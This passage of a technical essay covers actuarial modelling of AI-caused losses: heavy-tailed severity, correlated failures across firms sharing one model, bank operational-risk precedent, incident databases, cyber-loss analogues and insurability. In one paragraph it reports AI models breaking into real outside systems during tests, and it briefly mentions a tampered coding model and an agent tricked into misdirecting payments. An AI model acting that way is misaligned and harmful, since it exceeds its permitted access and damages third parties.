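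The table also shows how much the answer depends on α. An estimate of α from n losses has a standard error of about α/√n, so if 100 losses give an estimate of 1.5, the 95% interval is about 1.2 to 1.8. Over that interval, the single-loss approximation falls from $100 million to $2 million, or from $106 million to $4.4 million with the correction. Simulating more years would not narrow this range, because the simulation uses a fixed α.

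Errors in frequency matter much less. Doubling the number of failures multiplies the single-loss approximation by 2^(1/α), or about 1.6 when α is 1.5. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) treats a bank's capital requirement as essentially a very high quantile of the severity distribution. It also warns that such estimates can be too high on average, because underestimating α raises the quantile by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the example, estimates from 100 losses would average about $15.7 million when the correct single-loss figure is $10 million.

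### Many firms using the same model

Both the simulation and the formula assume that losses are independent. This is the assumption most likely to fail when many companies build products on the same language model.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $10 million whether or not the losses are related. If they are independent, about ten firms have a loss in a typical year. If every loss comes from the same defect in a shared model, there is a 99% chance of no losses and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

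Most real cases would lie in between. The middle column of the next table assumes a 0.2% chance each year that a shared defect hits all the firms. It also assumes that each firm's other losses are independent and bring its total risk back up to 1%.

| | Independent losses | One-fifth of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
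| Median year | $10 million | $8 million | $0 |
| Standard deviation | $3 million | $44 million | $99 million |
| 99.9% quantile | $21 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Sharing a fifth of the risk is enough to raise the 99.9% quantile to $1 billion. An insurer would probably not anticipate this from past losses, because a shared defect with a 0.2% chance of occurring each year has a 98% chance of being absent from ten years of records. Losses in those years would look independent and slightly lower than expected.

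Even a small correlation matters in a large pool. If n firms each have losses with standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, then

standard deviation of the total = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With 1,000 firms, a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation of the total, from about $3 million to $10 million. Doubling the number of firms makes the total more predictable relative to its mean when failures are independent, but with a positive correlation, adding firms eventually stops helping because each one is exposed to the same defect.

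An analyst could restore independence by counting each shared defect as one event, with a severity equal to the combined loss of all the firms it affects. Banks face the same choice when several losses have one cause, and international rules required them to set criteria for recording related losses. But the severity distribution of shared defects is hard to estimate, because there are far fewer of them than of ordinary failures.

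An upper bound on the total loss is easier to find than an estimate of it. If each firm's policy pays at most $1 million, an insurer covering 1,000 firms can lose no more than $1 billion. That bound is enough to check whether the insurer would survive, but setting a price also requires the probability of the shared defect. None of the insurance products reviewed in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* covers this kind of accumulation across insurers.

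### Clustered failures

Failures can also cluster within one firm, for example when a change in the news or a new kind of attack raises the failure rate for weeks. Peters and colleagues model this in banks by letting the rate itself vary at random from year to year. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, the count has the negative binomial distribution, with variance

Var(N) = λ + λ²/r

A smaller r means more clustering. With λ = 1,000 and r = 4, the standard deviation of the count is about 500, compared with 32 for a Poisson count.

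Gomes (2026) argues in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* that the Poisson distribution is rarely defensible for language model subscriptions, because people use them in bursts and some subscribers don't use them at all in a given period. Gomes models the provider's computing costs, not harm, but bursts of use would produce bursts of failures too.

The effect of clustering on total loss depends on the severity distribution. If every failure costs $100, clustering with r = 4 raises the 99.9% quantile of the annual total from about $110,000 to $330,000. If losses instead follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the quantile rises only from about $13 million to $14 million, because one enormous loss still determines the total in extreme years, and the probability of such a loss depends mainly on the average number of failures.

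This result requires losses to be independent of one another once the failure rate is known, and the probabilities of very high failure counts to fall at least exponentially as the count grows. A faulty update could violate both conditions. If it made a tax assistant apply the wrong tax rate to every return, the number of failures would depend on how many people used the assistant before someone noticed, and the losses would have the same cause and similar sizes.

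### Dependence between the number of failures and their size

In the earlier chatbot example, weeks with more failures also had more expensive ones, and multiplying the averages gave too low a total. Multiplying the averages can also give too high a total. If each failure had cost $10 in the weeks with 300 failures and $50 in the weeks with 100, the true mean weekly cost would have been $4,000, but multiplying the averages would still have given $6,000.

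When the common cause isn't known, an analyst can describe the dependence with a copula. This is a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one by linking their quantiles. Shi and Zhao (2019), in *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims*, use one to link the number of claims N to the size of each claim Y:

P(N ≤ n, Y ≤ y) = C(F_N(n), F_Y(y))

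F_N is the distribution of the count, F_Y is the distribution of severity, and C is the copula that joins them. If C multiplies its two inputs, count and severity are independent. Other choices of C make high counts tend to occur with large claims, or with small ones. To simulate a year, the analyst draws the count and then draws the losses from the severity distribution that the copula gives for that count.

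Shi and Zhao found a substantial negative relationship between the number and size of claims in property insurance, where policyholders with more claims tended to have smaller ones. They show that ignoring this relationship can bias pricing and capital decisions. For language models, the relationship could be negative or positive. Casual users may cause many trivial failures, while a wave of attacks may cause failures that are both frequent and serious. We can't tell from the property insurance result which pattern is more common in language models, and estimating the relationship for a particular model would require records of both failure counts and losses.

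Copulas can also link the losses of different firms, and the choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. Suppose two firms' losses have a correlation of 0.5 on the copula's underlying scale. With a Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal distribution, when one firm has its worst year in a thousand, the other has about a 5% chance of doing so too. That chance falls toward zero as the losses become more extreme. With a Student t copula with four degrees of freedom, it levels off at about 25%.

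Pittarello and colleagues include both copulas in their software, so trying each is easy, but choosing between them is much harder. In 1,000 years of paired records, each firm would have only about one such year, so the data would rarely show how often the two firms' years coincide. A simulation with a fitted correlation may therefore seem rigorous but omit most of the danger from a shared model.

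### Updates to the model

A model update can change both the frequency and severity of failures for every user on the same day. Suppose an update cuts failures in the Pareto example from 1,000 to 500 a year but lowers α from 1.5 to 1.3. The expected annual total falls from $3 million to $2.2 million, but its 99.9% quantile roughly doubles, from $13 million to $26 million.

The developer would notice the drop in frequency within weeks but would take much longer to notice the heavier tail. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 770 losses from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change in α. At 500 failures a year, collecting that many takes a year and a half, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model again.

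Pooling losses across versions gives more data, but the combined sample may not describe the current version. Discarding the old losses leaves too few to estimate the tail. One compromise is to draw a different frequency and α for each simulated version, based on how much past updates changed them. The forecast then includes the uncertainty from updates, though a developer with only a few versions can't estimate the typical change precisely.

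### The precedent of bank operational risk

Banks have already tried to calculate the worst year in a thousand from a small number of heavy-tailed losses. They did this for operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. In 2004, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced rules that let banks seek approval to use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against this risk.

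Many banks used the loss distribution approach, which is the compound loss model applied to a bank. Peters and colleagues describe the standard structure, which has 56 cells, one for each pairing of eight business lines with seven event types. The bank estimated a frequency and a severity distribution for each cell, calculated the cell's distribution of annual loss, and combined the cells.

The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) set a standard comparable to the 99.9% quantile of annual loss but did not prescribe a distribution. Banks needed at least five years of their own loss data, or three when they first adopted the approach. They also had to use other banks' losses, expert scenarios, and information about their business environment and controls. The Committee acknowledged that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable when the tail was heavy and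 losses were few, and it allowed scenarios to play a larger role in such cases.

Banks had to add the capital figures for different cells unless they convinced their supervisor that their correlation estimates were sound, including in periods of stress. Adding the figures treats the worst years of all the cells as coinciding, but the total can still be too low when losses have an infinite mean, even if the cells are independent. With 56 identical, independent cells and α = 0.8, the single-loss approximation for the whole bank is 56^(1/0.8), or about 153, times the figure for one cell, while adding the figures gives 56 times.

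In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the internal models. A review had found them complex and so varied that banks' results weren't comparable, which had eroded confidence in capital ratios. The Committee made its final decision in December 2017. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) adds that capital requirements had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that the sources of such losses, including fines for misconduct, were hard to predict with internal models. It also notes that banks have an incentive to understate risks when their own models set their minimum capital.

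The replacement is a single formula that multiplies an income-based component by a factor reflecting the bank's losses over the previous ten years. European Union rules no longer allow internal models for operational risk capital, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final report on amendments to ITS on internal model authorisations* (2025).

The compound loss model may still be useful despite the Committee's decision. Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, blames failures by regulators as well as banks. ORX's *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024) reports that many banks see an opportunity to adapt their old models for everyday risk management. The models may help a bank compare controls or explore scenarios, where a relative answer is often enough and the bank gains nothing directly by understating the risk.

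The Committee's concerns would also apply if such a model were used to set a language model developer's required insurance or capital. The developer would benefit from a low estimate, and two reasonable choices of α could produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten. The developer would also have worse data than a bank, since few versions of a language model stay in service for five years.

### Infinite means when harm has a limit

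*Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* notes that losses pooled from many banks can have such a heavy tail that a fitted distribution has no finite mean. But a bank can't lose more than it is worth, and an accident can't kill more people than are alive. Because such losses have an upper limit, their true mean must be finite, even if the data seem to come from a distribution with an infinite mean.

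Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, propose a way to use both facts. They stretch the range between the smallest loss L and the upper limit H so that it has no upper end. Each loss y becomes

z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

If L is $1,000 and H is $1 billion, the transformation barely changes a loss of $1 million, but it stretches $500 million to about $693 million and $999 million to about $6.9 billion. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched losses and then converts it back to the original scale. The resulting distribution follows a heavy tail over most of the range but bends smoothly toward the limit, and its mean and TVaR are finite.

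With α = 0.8, this method gives a mean loss of about $69,000. The average of 100 losses drawn from the same distribution would typically be only $10,000 to $15,000, because such a sample seldom includes the largest losses. The method corrects this underestimate. Cirillo and Taleb have also applied it to deaths in war, using the world's population as the limit.

One objection is that the analyst has to choose the limit H. Raising it from $1 billion to $1 trillion increases the mean from $69,000 to about $286,000 but hardly changes how well the curve fits the observed losses. If every loss is far below $1 billion, the analyst can't tell from the data which limit is right.

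The method also assumes that the heavy tail continues almost to the limit, H. About 83% of the $69,000 mean comes from the parts of losses above $316,000, a level that only one loss in 100 exceeds. The true mean would be much lower if something stopped losses from growing long before they reached H. For instance, a developer might shut down a failing model after the first $10 million of damage. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation can't detect such a cutoff if the sample contains no losses of that size.

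α is also uncertain. With 100 observed losses and an estimate of 0.8, its 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.96. Even with H fixed at $1 billion, the mean falls from about $340,000 to $19,000 across that interval. The limit guarantees a finite mean, but one still too uncertain to use as a precise price.

The choice of H is easier to defend when a contract sets it. In Gomes's model, a subscription with a hard usage cap limits what each customer can cost the provider, so the total cost can't exceed the sum of the caps. An insurance policy with a payment limit similarly limits what the insurer can lose. Neither contract limits the harm to the people a language model affects, who bear any loss above the cap.

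## From harmful outputs to recorded losses

A severity score describes an output, but an insurer pays for what happens afterward. The fifth premise, that scores track recorded losses, therefore depends on events outside any test of the model. Someone has to act on the output, any checks have to miss the mistake, and something of value has to be at stake. For one harmful output,

expected loss = P(someone acts on it) × P(checks miss it, given that someone acts) × cost if they do

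Suppose a coding agent proposes the same command to two companies, and the command would delete a customer database. At the first company, engineers run half of the agent's commands, a reviewer catches nine in ten of the destructive ones before they run, and restoring the data from a backup costs $20,000, so the expected loss is $1,000. At the second company, the agent runs its own commands without review, and the data, worth $1 million, has no backup, so the expected loss is $1 million. A rater who sees only the command has to give it the same severity score in both cases, despite the difference in expected loss.

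Exposure can also determine how heavy the tail is. Suppose each loss is the value at stake multiplied by a severity factor between 0 and 1, and the two are independent. If the value at stake has a Pareto tail with exponent α, so do the losses, whatever the distribution of the severity factor. A safer model makes large losses rarer without changing the shape of the tail. Halving every severity factor would divide the probability of a very large loss by 2^α, or about 1.6 if α is 0.7. An analyst who tested only the tail of the model's scores would miss the main cause of extreme losses.

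Harm becomes a recorded loss only if someone notices it, connects it to the AI system, puts a figure on it and reports the figure. A company that loses a contract because its chatbot quoted the wrong price may never find out why the customer left.

### What incident databases rate

Public databases of AI incidents rarely include dollar amounts, but some include severity ratings. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection based on media reports. Of these, 33 were rated negligible and 39 minor, together 96% of the total. Three were rated substantial and none severe.

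The ratings measure impact on national security, so their apparently light tail may not reflect other kinds of harm. The three substantial incidents were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian. They don't include two well-known fatal crashes, one involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and the other an Uber test car in 2018.

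Abraham and colleagues gave the four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, so the 75 incidents add up to 180. If the two fatal crashes are currently rated minor, moving them to severe would raise the total to 274, and the two crashes would make up more than a third of it. The weighted series rose slightly over time. The trend was not quite statistically significant, but the researchers took it as a possible sign that incidents were becoming more serious. Both crashes came early in the period, so moving them would turn the estimated rise into a slight fall. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a scale based on injuries, such as the KABCO scale for road crashes, whose top level is a death.

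The MIT AI Incident Tracker has more detailed ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes its June 2026 edition, which covers 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5. They cover ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a 1 and ten have a 5. A 1 often seems to mean little or no harm of that kind. For example, an incident that endangered airplane passengers has a 1 for malicious content.

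The scale gives only an order, so an analyst can't convert the ten top ratings into a loss. Giudici and colleagues count the incidents at each level rather than treating the ratings as amounts. They then measure how unevenly the counts are spread, using an extension of the Gini index of income inequality. Environmental and infrastructure harms scored highest on this measure, and they suggest that such categories may deserve closer examination.

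That suggestion is hard to defend, because the index is highest when every incident has the same rating, even if that rating is the lowest. For five levels and three ratings per harm, the maximum is 0.462, and environmental harm scored 0.461. On the researchers' separate measure of severity, environmental harm ranked last for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so almost every incident apparently had the same low environmental rating. Giudici and colleagues do caution that a high index doesn't by itself indicate greater severity.

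### A heavy tail in news coverage

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a heavy tail in a much larger collection, but it was in the amount of news coverage per incident. Their software grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. The average incident had about five reports, 30% had only one, and the largest had 151. A power law with an exponent of 2.53 fit the tail. If, as is usual, that exponent describes the probability density, the Pareto exponent α is 1.53.

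Counting the news articles about an incident gives a severity score with a true zero and equal steps, and nobody has to judge how bad the incident was. But the count measures how newsworthy the incident is. A chatbot that insults a celebrity could produce 100 articles and no insurance claim, while a billing error that overcharges 10,000 patients might produce one local story.

The tail also depends on how the software groups reports. Zhang and colleagues required every report in a group to match every other report. When they tried a looser rule that allowed chains of matches, more than 260,000 reports ended up in a single incident. Under the stricter rule, the largest group has 151 reports, one more than the 150 candidates that each search retrieved. The software ran two searches per report, so larger groups were possible, but the search limit may still have truncated the tail.

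RiskNet also assigns each incident one of the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act. These levels wouldn't solve the problem, because they classify uses of AI by legal risk rather than by the harm done. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the language model that assigned the levels also matched the expert-reviewed reference labels only 54% of the time.

### Missing incidents and missing denominators

California offers a rare check on news-based records because companies testing autonomous vehicles there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database month by month and found a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to nearly zero, but autonomous vehicle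 incidents in the database rose because media coverage had surged.

If larger losses are more likely to reach the public record, the recorded tail will be heavier than the true one. Suppose losses have a Pareto tail with exponent α, and the chance that a loss becomes public is proportional to its size raised to the power s. The recorded losses then have an exponent of α − s. For example, if one in 1,000 losses of $1,000 becomes public and every loss of $1 billion does, s could be 0.5. A true α of 1.5 would then appear in the records as 1, making the mean loss seem infinite when it is finite.

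A count of incidents also needs a denominator. California requires companies to report the miles their vehicles drive autonomously, which came to 23.4 million from December 2020 to November 2024. The database contains 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. This rate is flawed because some of the incidents happened outside California. The number of incidents was roughly flat over the period, while the number per mile appeared to fall, though not significantly.

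Nobody keeps a count of deepfakes comparable to mileage for cars, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. Stars measure interest in the software, which may have little to do with how many deepfakes people make.

Choosing the right denominator for an incident rate can be difficult even when a developer investigates its own incidents. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Dividing the four incidents by all cybersecurity tests would give a very low rate, while counting only the tests with an accidental connection, where a break-in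 was possible, could give a high one. Neither rate would apply to ordinary customers, who give the models different tasks and permissions. Estimating severity would require the costs of investigation and repair at the affected organizations.

### Cyber losses as a substitute

Cyber insurance has a longer record of losses than AI insurance, and the two risks overlap because both involve failures that can spread through shared software. Using cyber losses to model AI losses requires assuming that the two have similar distributions.

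Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analyzed 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and November 2008, mainly in the United States. The sizes of incidents involving more than about 70,000 identities followed a Pareto tail with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. With α below 1, a few huge incidents dominate the total, so the total grows faster than the number of incidents. Twice as many incidents would typically expose about 2.7 times as many identities.

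They trace this exponent largely to the organizations that held the data. Organization sizes have a heavy tail, the largest thefts grew faster than the size of the organization, and thieves who had broken in seemed about as likely to take many identities as a few. An insurer who applied α = 0.7 to AI agents would be assuming that an agent's access to valuable data is spread across customers in much the same way. This might be reasonable for agents that manage whole databases, but less so for a chatbot that answers one customer at a time.

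Chong, Linders and colleagues measured losses in dollars in *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023). Of 84,373 incidents in the United States, 3,978 (fewer than 5%) had a known loss. The median known loss was $60,000 and the mean was $7.1 million. One data breach cost $4 billion, more than half of the combined loss from all 610 breaches with a known cost. The researchers fitted four distributions, and the lognormal fit best for each type of incident. This seems to contradict the earlier study, because the lognormal has a finite mean.

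But Chong and colleagues didn't test a Pareto distribution, which is hard to distinguish from a lognormal over the range of the data. A lognormal tail gradually steepens as losses grow. With the parameters for data breaches, it falls about as fast as a Pareto tail with α = 0.7 near $100 million, 0.9 near $1 billion and 1.6 near $1 trillion. The two models could fit most of the recorded losses similarly and still give very different probabilities for a loss larger than any on record.

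*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studies events that affect many organizations at once. The researchers used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims, linked to over 5,000 claims. Most were "kittens", their term for events that cost less than $1 billion, and four were known catastrophes. Deductibles, policy limits and unsettled claims made the insured amounts incomplete, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year.

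A power law was plausible, with a density exponent of 1.74 and therefore a Pareto exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. Henderson and colleagues extend the curve to estimate that an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit data breach, the largest in their sample, would happen about once in 206 years. They assume MOVEit cost $2 billion, which puts the larger event at $200 billion.

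The 206-year figure is an average over 10,000 random resamples of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A few resamples with extremely long waits pull the average up. Combining the study's estimate of one MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years with the exponent of 0.74 gives a wait of about 127 years. The lognormal distribution fit slightly better than the power law on average, though the difference wasn't significant.

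The price of $200 billion assumes that cost is proportional to the number of victims, but CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024 had the highest estimated cost of the four catastrophes while ranking third by victims. If cost grows as the number of victims raised to the power k, the exponent for cost is 0.74/k. The mean cost is infinite at k = 1, where the exponent is 0.74, but finite at k = 0.5, where it is 1.48. Henderson and colleagues cite research showing that the cost per record falls as data breaches get larger, which suggests that k is below 1 for breaches. The same conversion would apply to Maillart and Sornette's exponent for stolen identities.

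### Lookalike distributions and scenario models

An analyst can also borrow data from the process that an AI system replaces. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a warehouse robot. The analyst starts with the distribution of picking times for older machines and mixes in a small share, ε, of values from a heavy-tailed distribution to represent failures specific to AI:

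F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_machine(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

This assumes that the AI system usually behaves like the older machine, and that experts can judge how often it fails badly and how bad those failures are. Perrier suggests updating the estimates as data arrive, but routine data mostly improve the first term. If experts set ε at 1 in 10,000, the rule of three implies that it would take about 30,000 runs without an extreme failure to show that they had set it too high. Those runs would provide no information about the size of extreme failures.

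Scenario models connect several such distributions. Perrier simulated a business with three stages (forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them) and compared the results with and without AI. One version linked the stages with a copula, and the other used a Markov chain in which the system moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure. The outcome was a total cost or delay in arbitrary units:

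| | Mean | 95% quantile | TVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, AI at every stage | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, AI at every stage | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

Adding AI lowered the mean loss in the copula version but raised it in the Markov version, so the results don't support Perrier's conclusion that AI typically lowers average losses. TVaR rose in both versions, but Perrier had built rare severe failures into the AI stages. At least one of these failures was also the wrong size. The supposedly extreme forecasting errors averaged 3.7, while ordinary errors had a standard deviation of 10, so the extreme errors were usually smaller than the ordinary ones.

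A scenario model is still useful for exploring causes. An analyst could use one to represent the steps from output to loss and estimate how much a second reviewer or a daily backup would reduce the expected loss. The analyst has to identify the important routes to a loss, and the resulting probabilities are only as accurate as the estimates for each step.

### Pricing from an agent's log

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* bases insurance prices on the actions an agent takes and the assets it can affect. The unit of insurance is one task for one customer, together with a log of the agent's actions. Fixed rules sort the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and making payments, then score each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. Irreversibility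 multiplies the other factors, so an action that only reads data adds nothing to the risk.

More rules combine these scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. The expected insurance payment is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is a discount for how clearly the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer pays. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the policy limit. Suppose p is 1%, v is 0.8, ρ is 10%, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $1 million. A loss of $60,000 then gives an expected payment of $360. If the same actions caused a $5 million loss at another company, the expected payment would be $7,200, and it would be far higher without the limit.

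An insurer can inspect each rule and replace it when real claims become available. Until then, the method assumes that its rules assign realistic costs. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels without changes. This suggests that specialists find the rules reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rules match actual losses. On 5,000 logs from a coding agent, the risk score ranked a dangerous run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple model based on which tools the agent used did slightly better, at 66%.

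*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* also limits what an insurer should cover. Unlike an agent with a defined role and restricted permissions, a general-purpose agent doesn't produce comparable records from one task to the next, and the paper concludes that such an agent is not insurable by itself.

### The dispute over insurability

Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers, argued in August 2026 that much of the risk of rare, severe AI losses has no usable probability. The argument relies on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which has known odds, and uncertainty, which doesn't. Gen Re describes two urns with 20 marbles each. One contains a single amber marble, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20. The other contains an unknown mix of amber and blue, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Gen Re compares the second urn to the failure of an AI model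 that many companies depend on, because no such event has yet happened at scale.

Its example is an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and $150 million a year in premiums. About 200 policyholders a year have ordinary incidents that cost $250,000 on average, for a total of $50 million, which the insurer can estimate from its own records. But 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant. If an attacker tampered with the assistant's underlying model so that it put a hidden weakness into their software, the insurer could lose up to $8 billion.

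Gen Re recommends limiting such losses in the contract. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for this kind of event, the maximum total payout is $400 million, or about 267% of annual premiums, whatever the event's probability. Ordinary claims bring the total to 300%, about the level at which many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying.

The special limit makes errors in the probability much less expensive. If the true annual probability is between 0.1% and 1%, the expected yearly cost of the event is between $8 million and $80 million without the limit, and between $400,000 and $4 million with it. The first range could decide whether the insurer makes a profit, while the second is less than 3% of premiums.

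The insurer still needs a probability to set a price. Setting aside $1.5 million a year for the $400 million event would break even if the event happened about once every 267 years. If all 4,000 companies lost $2 million each, the limit would leave them to bear $7.6 billion of the $8 billion total.

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic and believe that businesses could buy AI coverage with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They argue that claims records will always lag behind a technology that changes this quickly, so insurers should use performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data" in their formula of severity, probability and usage. They also propose a shared incident database, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, and partnerships with model developers to track customers' usage, which would provide the missing denominators. They cite the Closed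 Claims Project, in which pooling medical malpractice claims led to safer practices, fewer deaths and more available insurance.

Evaluations can't completely replace claims data, because losses also depend on what happens after a model fails. A more reliable model can cause more losses if people check its work less. Suppose the failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the share of failures that users miss rises from 10% to 30%. The rate of uncaught failures then rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. An insurer needs data from actual use to know whether this is happening.

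Adversarial testing can find a costly failure but can't show how likely it is in real use. If testers trick an agent into sending $2 million to the wrong account on their 500th attempt, we can't conclude that this will happen once in every 500 uses, because ordinary customers don't behave like testers and criminals may try many more times.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of an outside model provider, which are similar to Gen Re's case of the shared coding assistant. For society-wide catastrophes, they propose special arrangements such as an insurance fund owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. Gen Re accepts that insurers can price ordinary cyber incidents from their records. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether insurers can price ordinary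 AI failures before they have many claims.

Henderson and colleagues challenge Gen Re more directly by arguing that small shared events provide evidence about the probability of large ones. If they are right, we can learn something about the contents of the second urn. But their method works only if the large events come from the same distribution as the small ones, and none of the four catastrophes in their data involved a compromised AI model.

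Insurers could test the fifth premise directly by matching scored failures with later claims to estimate c, which sets how much each extra point multiplies the loss. If losses at a given score vary as much as data breach losses do, and the scores have a standard deviation of one point, insurers would need about 700 claims to estimate c to within 0.1. They would also need enough claims from failures with the highest scores to check whether the same c applies there.
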